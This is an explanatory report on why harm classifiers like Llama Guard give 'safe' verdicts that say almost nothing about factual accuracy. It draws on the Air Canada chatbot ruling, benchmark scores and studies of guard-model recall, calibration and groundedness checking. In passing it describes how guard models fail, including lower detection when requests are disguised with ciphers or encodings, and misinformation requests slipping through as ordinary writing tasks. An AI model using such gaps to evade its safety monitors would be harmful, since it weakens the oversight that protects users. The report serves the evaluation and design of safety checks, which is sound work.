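# Why harm classifiers cannot certify that an assistant's answers are true

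## What do harm checks and accuracy checks each look for?

Many companies that use language models to answer questions from customers, patients and voters run automatic checks on the answers before anyone reads them. Harm checks look for content such as threats, hate or help with building a weapon, while accuracy checks try to establish whether an answer is true. People easily confuse the two because both end in a pass or a fail and both are often called safety checks. A harm check compares the answer with a list of prohibited content and doesn't check the facts. A polite, lawful answer can therefore pass even if it is false, so a pass gives almost no assurance that the answer is true.

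### From question to screen

A deployed assistant is a language model in use by real people, together with its instructions, the documents it can search, its filters and its interface. Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on an airline's website whether the airline will refund part of a fare after a trip to a funeral. In a typical design, an input filter checks the question first. The filter is usually a harm classifier, a model that labels a prompt or an answer as allowed or disallowed under a written list of harm categories. A harm classifier built from a language model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is called a guard model. A question about refunds fits none of the harm categories, so the filter lets it through.

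A search program then fetches passages from the airline's help pages and fare rules. The model receives these passages with the question and the airline's instructions, and uses them to write a reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. An output filter, often the same harm classifier, labels the reply. If the label is "safe", the interface displays the reply, perhaps with a link to one of the pages.

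An airline's assistant can give a false answer if the search fetches last year's fare rules, the model misreads this year's, or the interface links to the wrong page. None of these faults makes the reply's wording ruder or more dangerous, so catching them takes a separate accuracy check, which the airline may not have installed.

### Terms and measures

Accuracy covers several properties, and an answer can have one without another. An answer is factually correct if what it asserts is true at the time of the answer. It is grounded if a given set of source texts supports its claims, whether or not those texts are true. If the airline changes its refund rule in March, and in June the assistant answers from a February help page, the answer is fully grounded but wrong. An answer can also be correct but ungrounded, as when a model reproduces the right rule from its training data and the fetched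 passages don't mention it. Citation support is narrower than either property, and requires that a cited source exist and back the particular claim attached to it.

The rest of this report is mainly about confident falsehoods, which are false claims stated fluently and without hedging that seem plausible to the reader. Certifying accuracy against them means giving justified assurance, at a stated confidence level, that the error rate in a defined use stays below a stated bound. An example is "With 95% confidence, fewer than one in a hundred of our refund answers is false." Reporting that an answer passed a filter does not certify accuracy, because it gives no bound on the error rate.

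Recall, false positive rate and residual error rate describe how well any detector works. Suppose a detector checks 100 answers, 10 of them false, and flags 8 of the false answers and 9 of the 90 true ones. Its recall, the share of bad items it flags, is 8 out of 10, or 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of good items it wrongly flags, is 9 out of 90, or 10%. More than half of its 17 flags are false alarms. Its residual error rate, the share of passed answers that are still false, is 2 out of 83, or 2.4%. A detector that flagged one answer in ten at random would pass 90 answers on average, 9 of them false, so the error rate would stay at 10%.

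Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold above which to flag an item. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the scores separate bad items from good ones across all thresholds. It is the probability that a random bad item scores higher than a random good one. Suppose two false answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three true answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The false answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

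### The Air Canada refund

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, provides a well-documented example of a confident falsehood. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. According to the reply, a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate by submitting a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims made after travel.

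Moffatt relied on the reply, bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and a ticket back for $845.38, and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Air Canada refused to pay. In February 2023 one of its representatives conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", and pointed to the link. The airline argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong. The airline had to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

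Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The exchange took place some weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the reply may well have come from a script and not from a language model. As a piece of text it is still a good test case for the four kinds of check that companies now use:

- A harm classifier would have compared the reply with a list of prohibited content, and a polite paragraph about refunds matches nothing on such a list.
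- A groundedness checker, which compares an answer with supplied sources and flags claims they do not support, would have had a contradiction to find if those sources included the bereavement page.
- A citation check would have compared the linked page with the claim attached to it.
- A measure of the model's own uncertainty would have registered signs of guessing, such as different answers to the same question, and a fixed script would have produced none.

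A citation check that tested only the sentence containing the link could have passed the answer. In the reply as the tribunal quotes it, the link is in the opening sentence, which states that reduced fares exist. The linked page supports that statement, but the false claim comes later in the reply.

### Separate in the documents, joined in the products

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats harmful content and false content as separate risks. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), a companion to the general AI risk framework it released in January 2023, lists twelve risks. The second is "confabulation", meaning confidently stated but erroneous or false content that may mislead users. The third, defined separately, is dangerous, violent or hateful content. NIST says confabulation occurs because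 generative models approximate the statistical distribution of their training data, which can produce either accurate or inaccurate sentences. The term also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, so it includes ungrounded answers as well as false ones.

Model developers also test for harm and accuracy separately. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main score on difficult safety prompts is the "safe completion rate", which counts responses and actions that the company's policies do not disallow. By that measure, a courteous reply with the wrong refund deadline would count as safe. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* has separate entries for disallowed content and hallucinations, and the hallucination tests measure factual errors.

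Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers safeguards and harmlessness in one chapter and factual hallucinations in a later chapter on alignment. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but on factual questions that it had to answer without looking anything up, its net accuracy was higher than that of every earlier Claude model except Mythos 5. Anthropic also says that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will block some benign uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin against cyberattacks. Anthropic accepted more false positives to catch a larger share of misuse, not of factual errors.

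Product catalogues blur the distinction between harm checks and accuracy checks. The industry now calls almost any automatic check around a model a "guardrail". Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails includes both filters for hate, insults, sexual content and violence and a "contextual grounding check" that compares an answer with supplied text. Microsoft put its groundedness detector in a service called Azure AI Content Safety. A customer can therefore turn on harm filters, leave the grounding check off, and still truthfully tell an auditor that the assistant has guardrails.

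The shared vocabulary makes it easy to confuse harm checks with accuracy checks, but there is little direct evidence on how many practitioners do. Nobody seems to have surveyed engineers or buyers on what they take a "safe" verdict to mean. The Air Canada decision doesn't settle the question either, since it contains nothing on whether the airline ran a filter, let alone trusted one.

### How often current assistants are wrong

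The mistake would cost little if assistants were almost always right. How often they are wrong depends a good deal on who picks the questions and how strictly they mark the answers. One broad measure is the FACTS suite, a set of four benchmarks from Google. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe the parts:

- Parametric has 2,104 factual questions that a model must answer from memory.
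- Search has 1,884 questions, and every model gets the same web search tool.
- Grounding calls for long answers drawn only from a supplied document.
- Multimodal has about 1,500 questions about images, and an answer counts only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts none.

An LLM judge, a language model that grades a model's output, marks the answers, and the overall score is the average of the four. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 of the examples and kept the rest private, which limits how far developers can tune a model to the test.

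In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top overall score, 68.8%. It scored 83.8% on Search, 76.4% on Parametric (recall from memory), 69.0% on Grounding and only 46.1% on Multimodal. Some lower-ranked models had much larger gaps between recall and grounding. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on Parametric and 36.2% on Grounding, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on Parametric and 62.1% on Grounding. Recalling facts and staying within a document are evidently different abilities, and a good score on one does not reliably predict a good score on the other.

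A score of 68.8% doesn't mean that assistants misinform people 31% of the time, because the benchmark's questions are deliberately hard and a refusal to answer counts as a miss. Parametric, for example, includes only questions that five strong open-weight models (models anyone can download) had all failed. On Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro declined only 1.4% of the questions and answered about 22% wrongly. GPT-5 mini answered fewer wrongly, about 16%, even though it got only 16.0% right, because it declined 67.6%.

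The judges make mistakes too. When Cheng and colleagues compared the Multimodal judge with human annotators, it caught 78.3% of the answers that contained a contradiction and wrongly flagged 17.7% of those that did not. There is also a conflict of interest, because a Google model grades a Google benchmark that a Google model leads. This probably did not decide the rankings, since human annotators verified the reference answers, and on Parametric a mixed panel of judges from three companies ranked the models in the same order.

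The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader by 25 March 2026 in both Search, with 85.56%, and Parametric, with 78.93%. These scores were two or three points higher than the December leader's.

In October 2026 the consultancy Dewey Square Group, working for a nonprofit, asked seven consumer chatbots about the logistics of voting in the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by NPR, reports that 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained an error that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude was wrong or out of date on one voting question in three and ChatGPT on one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. One error gave voter registration deadlines for a Michigan district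 that were later than the real ones. Like the Air Canada reply, it could harm a user who relied on it, in this case by making them lose the chance to vote.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a similar weakness when it tested leading chatbots for *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its staff asked the chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were reliable, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all of it.

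The highest failure rate comes from the strictest marking. Saturn, a technology firm that serves financial advisers and so has some interest in the outcome, put 121 questions about money to 18 models, five times each. Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 current models failed 57% of the time on average, and the best, Claude Opus 5, passed 61%. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were omissions. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures, or roughly 3 or 4 answers in every 100, which is a closer measure of confident falsehoods than the 57%. Saturn also found that the wrong answers had the same fluent, authoritative tone as the right ones, so a customer had no clear way to tell them apart.

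## Why does a "safe" verdict say almost nothing about truth?

Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter guard model, shows most clearly how a harm classifier reaches a "safe" verdict, because Meta has published the text the model receives and the format of its reply.

### From category list to verdict

For each check, software builds a prompt from a template. The template in Meta's documentation opens with an instruction to look for unsafe content in either the user's or the assistant's messages. It then lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate, self-harm and specialised financial, medical or legal advice. Companies can rewrite the list to suit their own rules. The software inserts the conversation after the list. To check an answer, it includes the user's question as well, for context. The prompt ends with an instruction to assess only the last message, giving "safe" or "unsafe"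 on the first line and, for unsafe content, the category numbers on the second.

The guard model then generates a reply as any language model does. It computes a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a higher logit means a more probable token. Only the tokens for "safe" and "unsafe" matter for the verdict. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, convert the two logits, written z, into a probability:

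P(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If the logit for "safe" is 3 points higher than the logit for "unsafe", the probability of "unsafe" is 1/(1 + e³), or about 4.7%. The company would pass this answer with a threshold of 50% but block it with a stricter threshold of 3%. Meta scored the previous version in much the same way, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for *Llama Guard 3 8B*.

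*Tutorial*, by LuisVasquezBSC, provides code for reading Llama Guard 3's harm score and tries it on a harmless answer about how to stop a process in Linux, which scored about 0.00004. That score estimates how likely the answer is to be unsafe and doesn't measure whether the command works. In Meta's sample conversation, a user asks the colour of the sky and the assistant replies that it is blue. No harm category covers naming the wrong colour, so "green" should pass just as easily.

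### What the training labels record

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first version of the model, gives the fullest account of the labelling. The researchers took opening messages from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness, and had a Llama model write replies, some cooperative and some refusals. Meta's red team, whose usual job is to provoke harmful output, then gave each example four labels: a category for the prompt, a category for the response, and a safe-or-unsafe label for each. The finished set held 13,997 prompts and responses. None of the four labels recorded whether a response was true.

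A "safe" verdict means that the text violates no category listed in the prompt, not that it is harmless in general. To train the model to apply whatever list it receives, Inan and colleagues took examples that violated a category, deleted that category from the prompt and changed the label to "safe". Instructions for making an illegal gun therefore count as "safe" if the list doesn't cover weapons.

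Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on data from two Llama Guard 3 models, plus new multilingual and multi-image examples, according to the model card that NVIDIA reproduces. Either humans or Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger language model, labeled the data for one of those earlier models, according to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*. In both cases, the labels follow the hazard categories.

### The argument and its weak points

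The case against reading "safe" as "true" rests on four premises:

1. The training labels record policy violations.
2. Most false statements violate no policy.
3. The true and false versions of an ordinary sentence look alike.
4. The classifier receives no reference text to compare them with.

If these premises hold, training does not reward the classifier for separating true answers from false ones, and its input contains little information that would help it do so. A "safe" verdict should then barely change the probability that an answer is true. Each premise has exceptions, so the verdict can still carry a little information about truth.

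Only a few of the labelling policy's categories, such as incorrect voting information, mention falsehood. A labeller who follows the policy has no reason to check facts for the other categories.

Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested whether false statements usually escape the policy, at least for requests. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, they collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false, concentrating on topics where a falsehood could do harm, and turned them into requests for articles. They then swapped in people and places from around the world to produce 83,660 requests in each of eight languages. In English, the first Llama Guard flagged 4.2% of the requests, Llama Guard 2 flagged 6.1% and Llama Guard 3 flagged 42.6%. Khan and colleagues attribute the jump mainly to a new defamation category. Many of the requests fitted no category, such as one for an article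 about full-time jobs falling throughout the Biden administration.

These guards should flag an honest mistake about a refund far less often than a request to spread a damaging lie. The 42.6% figure doesn't measure lie detection, because the test set had no true counterparts to its false examples. A guard may flag a request for an article about a politician's crime as defamation whether or not the politician committed it.

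The premise that true and false sentences look alike is only approximately right, because a guard model is a language model and may have absorbed relevant facts in training. Those facts could help it judge whether "apply before you travel" or "apply after you travel" is true, although the two differ by one word and neither is ruder or more fluent. Two experiments with general-purpose models suggest how much such knowledge helps. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a model rated 40 true claims only 0.77 points more believable on average than 240 false claims that GPT-4o had written about the same events. Where the model reported no reliable knowledge of the false claims, the gap was 0.28 points. *Beyond Belief* (2026) reports gaps of 2.09 to 2.43 points between credible news and archived claims that fact-checkers had already debunked. For the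 two models that also rated newly generated falsehoods, the gap was 1.80 and 1.48 points smaller on those. The archived and generated items also differed in format and source, so the comparison can't show that generation itself makes a falsehood harder to spot. Still, stored knowledge seems to help least with new or obscure claims, and one airline's current refund rule is likely to be both.

Meta also warns in its model card that judging defamation, intellectual property and elections may require up-to-date facts, and it recommends more complex systems where those categories matter a great deal.

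The template has no place for a reference text. The classifier receives only the conversation, and its verdict on an answer can depend heavily on the question. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe questions and replaced every answer with a blank space. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe question and 16.4% after an unsafe one, though it was equally harmless in both cases. So a polite question about fares by itself makes a "safe" verdict on the answer more likely.

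### Four combinations of safety and truth

Whether an answer violates the policy is separate from whether it is true, so an answer can fall into any of four groups. The table below assumes a classifier that applies Llama Guard 4's default list without error. The fare rule in the table comes from the Air Canada case.

| Correct verdict | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | "You must apply for the bereavement fare before you travel." | "You can travel first and apply within 90 days." |
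| Unsafe | A private person's real bank details | A claim that followers of one religion are born criminals |

Some answers in the "unsafe and true" group are useful. The default list prohibits specialised medical advice, so on a literal reading a correct dose for a named patient breaks the policy, while a wrong date for the discovery of penicillin doesn't. Improving the classifier would not change any of the verdicts in the table, because they are already correct under the policy.

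### Working the probabilities

Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers, 1,000 of them false, and a harm classifier flags 2% of the false answers and 0.5% of the true ones. These invented rates allow for some connection between harm and falsehood, since a false answer is four times as likely to be flagged as a true one. The classifier flags 20 false answers and 45 true ones. Of the 9,935 answers that pass, 980 are false, so the check lowers the share of false answers only from 10% to 9.9%.

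The general formula is Bayes' rule. Let f be the share of answers that are false, r the share of false answers that the classifier flags, and a the share of true answers that it flags. Then:

P(false given "safe") = f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

When r equals a, the formula reduces to f, just as with random flagging. A guard that flagged 42.6% of false claims and 42.6% of their true counterparts would do no better. The difference between the two rates is what matters, and a test on false claims alone can't measure it.

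A flag is more informative than a pass in this example. Of the 65 flagged answers, 20 (31%) are false, about three times the original rate. But the classifier flags too few answers to remove much error. Even if all 65 flagged answers had been false, 935 of the 9,935 passed answers would still be false, or 9.4%. To halve the error rate to 5% while still flagging 0.5% of true answers, the classifier would need to flag about 53% of the false ones, and it would then be working as an accuracy check.

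### How well guard models detect harm

A "safe" verdict is some evidence that an answer is harmless, but weaker evidence than the word implies. On Meta's in-house English test, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% when it judged answers. The copy of the model card on Hugging Face gives an average recall of 43% and a false positive rate of 3% for seven other languages. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's answers are harmful and that the English rates apply. Out of 10,000 answers, the guard catches 69 harmful ones, misses 31, and wrongly flags 1,089 harmless ones. The share of harmful answers among those that pass is 0.35%, down from 1% of all answers. This is a reduction of about two-thirds, compared with about one-seventieth for falsehoods in the earlier example.

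*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples. Qwen Guard, a model from Alibaba, had the highest recall at 84%, but the published figures imply that it also flagged about 46% of the safe samples. Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 33%, and MetaHateBERT, a small hate-speech classifier, had the lowest at 16%.

Much of the gap between 33% and Meta's own 69% probably exists because the benchmark and Llama Guard 4 follow different policies. Llama Guard 4 caught 81% of the violent content but only 12% of the profanity, which isn't on its list. The results also call for caution because Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts and took most of their labels from automatic toxicity scores rather than human judgement. They also removed 115 misinformation and disinformation items as a different kind of risk, keeping only a small health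 category. A high score on this benchmark therefore isn't evidence that a classifier can detect falsehoods in general.

Tests on other material give results in the same broad range. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on the same balanced sets of about 200 items each. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so it missed most of the items in a set with a broader range. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guards on material that included the final answers of four language models, with labels from a majority vote of three other models. The best guard on those answers, YuFeng-XGuard-8B, missed 10.6% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of flags that are correct, was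 86.1%, against 62.9% for Llama Guard 4. Newer guards are clearly better at this job, but YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 on final answers fell to 35.2% when users disguised their requests with simple ciphers or encodings.

A company can rely on the score to decide which verdicts a person should review only if the score is calibrated, meaning that verdicts given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Researchers measure miscalibration by grouping verdicts by confidence and averaging the groups' gaps between confidence and accuracy, with larger groups counting for more. If a guard is 95% confident in 100 verdicts and gets 80 right, the gap for that group is 15 points. Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on 12 datasets and found they tended to be overconfident. On answers, the average gap was 11.4 points for the best guard and 24.0 for Llama Guard 3.

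More recently, Hu found that dedicated guards were better calibrated than general-purpose models, with an average gap of 13 points against 20.5, on datasets with no documented overlap with the guards' training data. But accuracy and calibration don't always go together. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's proposed model. Even a perfectly calibrated score would only give the probability that the answer breaks a rule on the list.

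In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions, on topics such as covert poisoning and deliberate overdose, and gave them to four guards. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 98.6% and OpenAI's moderation tool blocked 46.0%. The reported figure for ShieldGemma is 98.5%, although its raw count of 1,044 questions works out to 94.9%. The guards were judging questions, so no answer had to be correct for a guard to score well, but a hospital's buyer could easily take "blocks over 98%" as a sign that the medical answers are reliable.

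For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran 1,000 harmless clinical questions based on the US medical licensing exam. Llama Guard 3 1B blocked 74 and passed 926. The exam questions have known answers, so the team could have checked how many of the 926 a model would get wrong, but in the guard test they counted only which questions the filter blocked.

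## Can a harm classifier be trained or instructed to catch falsehoods?

Some harm categories depend on truth, so a classifier that applied them without error would have to catch certain falsehoods. A company could also add more such categories or write its own. In practice this helps only a little. Classifiers can learn to recognise requests for propaganda and topics on which mistakes are dangerous, but there is little evidence that they can distinguish true answers from false ones unless someone supplies the facts.

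### Llama Guard 4's categories

Two categories in the Llama Guard 4 model card, as NVIDIA reproduces it, depend on whether a response is false. Defamation covers responses that are "both verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation". Elections covers incorrect information about electoral systems, including the time, place or manner of voting.

The sentence "The mayor took a bribe from a builder in May" is defamatory if false and ordinary news if true. A classifier can detect that it accuses a living person of a crime, but checking whether the accusation is true requires an outside record. Similarly, the elections category covers the late registration deadlines that a chatbot gave for a Michigan district in October 2026, but a classifier would need the district's real deadlines for that election to catch the error.

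Meta's warning about up-to-date facts covers both categories. The model card gives no separate score for either. Its 69% recall for English answers is an average over 13 equally weighted categories, so a guard with zero recall on elections and 75% on the other 12 would get the same score.

The specialised advice category covers financial, medical or legal advice, and responses that present dangerous activities or objects as safe. The second part depends on whether a claim of safety is true, but the sample policy in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* leaves it out and prohibits all specialised advice. That wording prohibits an answer that gives the correct dose of a drug as well as one that gives ten times that dose.

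A blanket ban on medical advice can still lower the error rate if that advice is wrong more often than other answers. Suppose 1,000 of an assistant's 10,000 answers give medical advice, and 20% of those are wrong, against 5% of the rest. Blocking all the advice lowers the error rate from 6.5% to 5%, but also blocks 800 correct answers.

Detecting health advice is a separate task from judging whether it is correct. *Don't Be My Doctor!* (Cheng, Gentile and colleagues, 2024) introduced HeAL, a benchmark for detecting health advice, with 402 samples from three health websites and Reddit. Annotators labelled 241 samples as health advice and 161 as something else, but they didn't label the advice as right or wrong. One sample tells people with leg cramps to keep walking through the discomfort, because this helps the muscles develop other routes for blood flow. It would get the same label if it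 told them to sit down at once.

GPT-4o had the best F1 score of the six models in the test. It caught 93.4% of the advice but also flagged 58 of the 161 other samples. The test dates from 2024, and newer models may well do better, but even a perfect detector of advice would not measure the quality of that advice.

### Guards with a misinformation category

GLiGuard, a small guard model from Fastino Labs, has a Misinformation category. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, define it as demonstrably false claims presented as fact, including claims about health, science and elections. A confident falsehood fits this definition well, but it doesn't fit the labels used to train the model.

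GLiGuard's training data began with the training set of an older guard, WildGuard, which supplied labels for whether the prompt is safe, whether the response is safe, and whether the response is a refusal. GPT-4.1 then assigned a harm category to each unsafe example, using only the text and its safety label. Every safe example was automatically labeled "benign". If the set contains a polite falsehood labeled "safe", GLiGuard was therefore trained to treat it as *not* misinformation.

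Zaratiana and colleagues report GLiGuard's results on nine safety benchmarks but give no separate score for the misinformation category. Their error analysis shows that GLiGuard passed a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent, and another for a blog giving three reasons why anorexia is a healthy lifestyle. Missing knowledge probably doesn't explain these failures, because the claims are so obviously false. The team describes such prompts as misinformation requests phrased as ordinary writing tasks. GLiGuard's false alarms often came from trigger words, as when it flagged the remark "If I don't burn it down, I'm set back years financially."

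Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a narrower category, "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines as the deliberate creation or spread of demonstrably untrue information about government actions, historical events or public figures. The word "deliberate" seems to exclude honest mistakes, which are a company's main worry with its own assistant. The "Unethical Acts" category also mentions "misinformation regarding ethics", without explaining the phrase.

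The Qwen team trained the guard on more than 1.19 million examples and used votes from several Qwen models to label those that people had not annotated. The team also wrote pairs of prompts with similar wording and opposite labels, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of danger. The same method could in principle train a guard to catch false answers, but someone would have to look up the correct answer for each pair, such as a right and a wrong refund deadline. The report describes no such pairs.

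A guard trained this way may learn to react to the topic rather than to falsehood. In *TWGuard* (2026), a study of guards on Taiwanese material, Qwen3Guard's strict setting flagged 21 safe samples, 18 of which concerned politics. One asked the model to play the President of Taiwan and give a neutral analysis of the war in Ukraine, a request that makes no factual claim. The sample is small, and the analysis doesn't identify the category behind each flag, but one would expect this pattern if the guard had learned to treat political topics as political falsehoods.

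### What GlobalLies measures

Khan and colleagues tested three generations of Llama Guard on misinformation requests from GlobalLies, a dataset they built from false claims that spread in 2025 in the United States, Turkey, Pakistan, Nigeria, Nepal, Iran, Cameroon and the Arab countries. They turned the claims into 440 templates for article requests, with blanks for names and places, and translated each template into eight languages. They filled the blanks from a list of 6,867 people, places and groups covering 195 countries. One template asks for an article on how women are banned from driving in a given city.

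The table shows the percentage of requests each guard flagged as unsafe, with the newest guard first and the languages sorted by that guard's flag rate.

| Language | Llama Guard 3 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 50.3 | 10.2 | 0.7 |
| Arabic | 46.7 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| English | 42.6 | 6.1 | 4.2 |
| Nepali | 42.2 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| French | 37.8 | 8.3 | 1.5 |
| Turkish | 33.8 | 7.6 | 0.2 |
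| Farsi | 31.9 | 4.7 | 0.2 |
| Igbo | 9.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Llama Guard 3 flagged half of the requests in Urdu and fewer than a tenth in Igbo, although a claim's truth doesn't depend on its language. Khan and colleagues think limited training data explains the Igbo figure. A classifier that could detect falsehoods would also do badly in Igbo if it had seen little of the language, so the gap doesn't prove that Llama Guard 3 isn't detecting falsehoods. The jump between the second and third generations is better evidence of that, because its likely cause is a policy change, the addition of a defamation category.

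Khan and colleagues did not run the same test on true claims for comparison. They had most of the material they needed, since they also wrote 400 article requests based on claims that the same fact-checkers had confirmed, but they used these requests to test a different safeguard.

Even a perfect score on GlobalLies would reveal little about mistakes in ordinary answers. In GlobalLies, the user supplies the falsehood and asks for an article about it, and the guard judges the request before any model replies. In the Air Canada case, the customer asked an honest question and the falsehood first appeared in the answer, so a filter on the customer's message would have found no false claim.

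The dataset also has a small labelling problem, because filling a template with a new country can accidentally make the claim true. Two of the researchers checked 50 random requests and agreed that 2 could count as true, which is too few to affect the main result.

When a classifier misses a request for the kind of misuse that GlobalLies does cover, the model often complies. Without a filter, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the article for about 65% of the English requests concerning Australia and 83% of those concerning Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with lower scores on the UN's Human Development Index, though the correlation was modest.

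### Policies that the company writes

A company that finds the standard categories too narrow can write its own policy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025 and trained to label content by reasoning from a supplied policy. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark for guards that work from a policy in the prompt, gives the model the policy and the required output format in one message and the conversation in another.

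There is good evidence that the written policy affects the verdict. *LPG* (2026) removed the whole policy from the prompts of three models, including a dedicated guard called DynaGuard-8B. The models then mostly defaulted to "safe", and their F1 scores fell from a range of 26.9% to 56.6% to below 6%. The order of the rules also mattered, as shuffling them left one model's verdicts unchanged only about 80% of the time.

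Newer guards can handle long policies. With 51 to 100 rules in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model in *AdaGuard* (2026) gave the right overall verdict for 88.4% of examples and identified the exact set of broken rules for 77.2%.

Training for a new criterion can also work. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) tested whether guard models could judge if an AI agent's sequence of actions complied with a company policy. Existing safety guards mostly scored below 60% accuracy, while a 4-billion-parameter model trained for the task reached 90.1%. That model received both the policy and the record of actions, so its input contained what it needed to decide. A harm classifier usually has no such evidence about whether an answer is true, so this result doesn't show that training would work for truth.

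Suppose an airline adds this rule: "Flag any reply that gives an incorrect refund deadline." The guard has no correct deadline to compare replies with. If the airline instead writes, "Customers must apply for bereavement fares before they travel. Flag any reply that contradicts this," a competent guard could catch the Air Canada reply, because the policy now contains a reference text. The guard is then working as a groundedness checker with a very short source. The airline has to write down every rule that its assistant might get wrong and update the policy whenever a rule changes.

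Following a written policy is hard even when the text contains all the necessary evidence. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) gave several guards the same policy with 14 harm categories. On assistants' answers, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 of 64.7%, the smaller one 67.9%, and Mistral's Shieldstral 71.0%. Iris, which learned the policy in training and doesn't need it in the prompt, scored 89.0%.

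The gap widened when Ovalle and colleagues set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe answers. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard then caught 31.0% of the harmful answers, and Iris caught 93.2%. Reflection, the company that makes Iris, also wrote the policy and built the test, which probably favours its own model. None of the 14 categories is misinformation, so the test doesn't show how well any of these guards would apply a rule against falsehoods.

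### Granite Guardian keeps the tests apart

IBM's Granite Guardian shows that one model can check for both harm and accuracy problems by running separate tests. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (*Granite Guardian*, 2025) trained it to answer "yes" or "no" for one risk definition at a time. The harm test needs only the messages and a definition of harm. The groundedness test also needs source documents, and its definition covers claims that the documents contradict or don't support.

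The training data also differ. For harm, annotators labelled 7,000 prompts and responses as safe or unsafe, and the team added synthetic examples. For groundedness, the team generated wrong answers to questions about supplied passages and contrasted them with the correct ones. Unlike the harm labels, these labels depend on what the passages state.

An example in IBM's documentation shows the difference between the groundedness test and the harm test. An assistant states that Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* on 24 December 1922. The supplied document says the film was first shown on 16 July 1964 and gives 24 December 1922 as Mekas's date of birth. The groundedness test flags the answer when given that document. The harm test has no basis for flagging the sentence with either date, because neither makes it harmful.

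In the 2025 paper, the 8-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.758 and an AUROC of 0.871 on harm, and an average AUROC of 0.854 on groundedness. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* reports that the April 2026 version had an F1 of 0.79 on harm and a balanced accuracy of 0.76 on groundedness. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad items flagged and the share of good items passed, so guessing gives 0.5. The harm and groundedness scores come from different datasets, and the 2026 pair also uses different measures, so comparing the scores doesn't show which test is harder.

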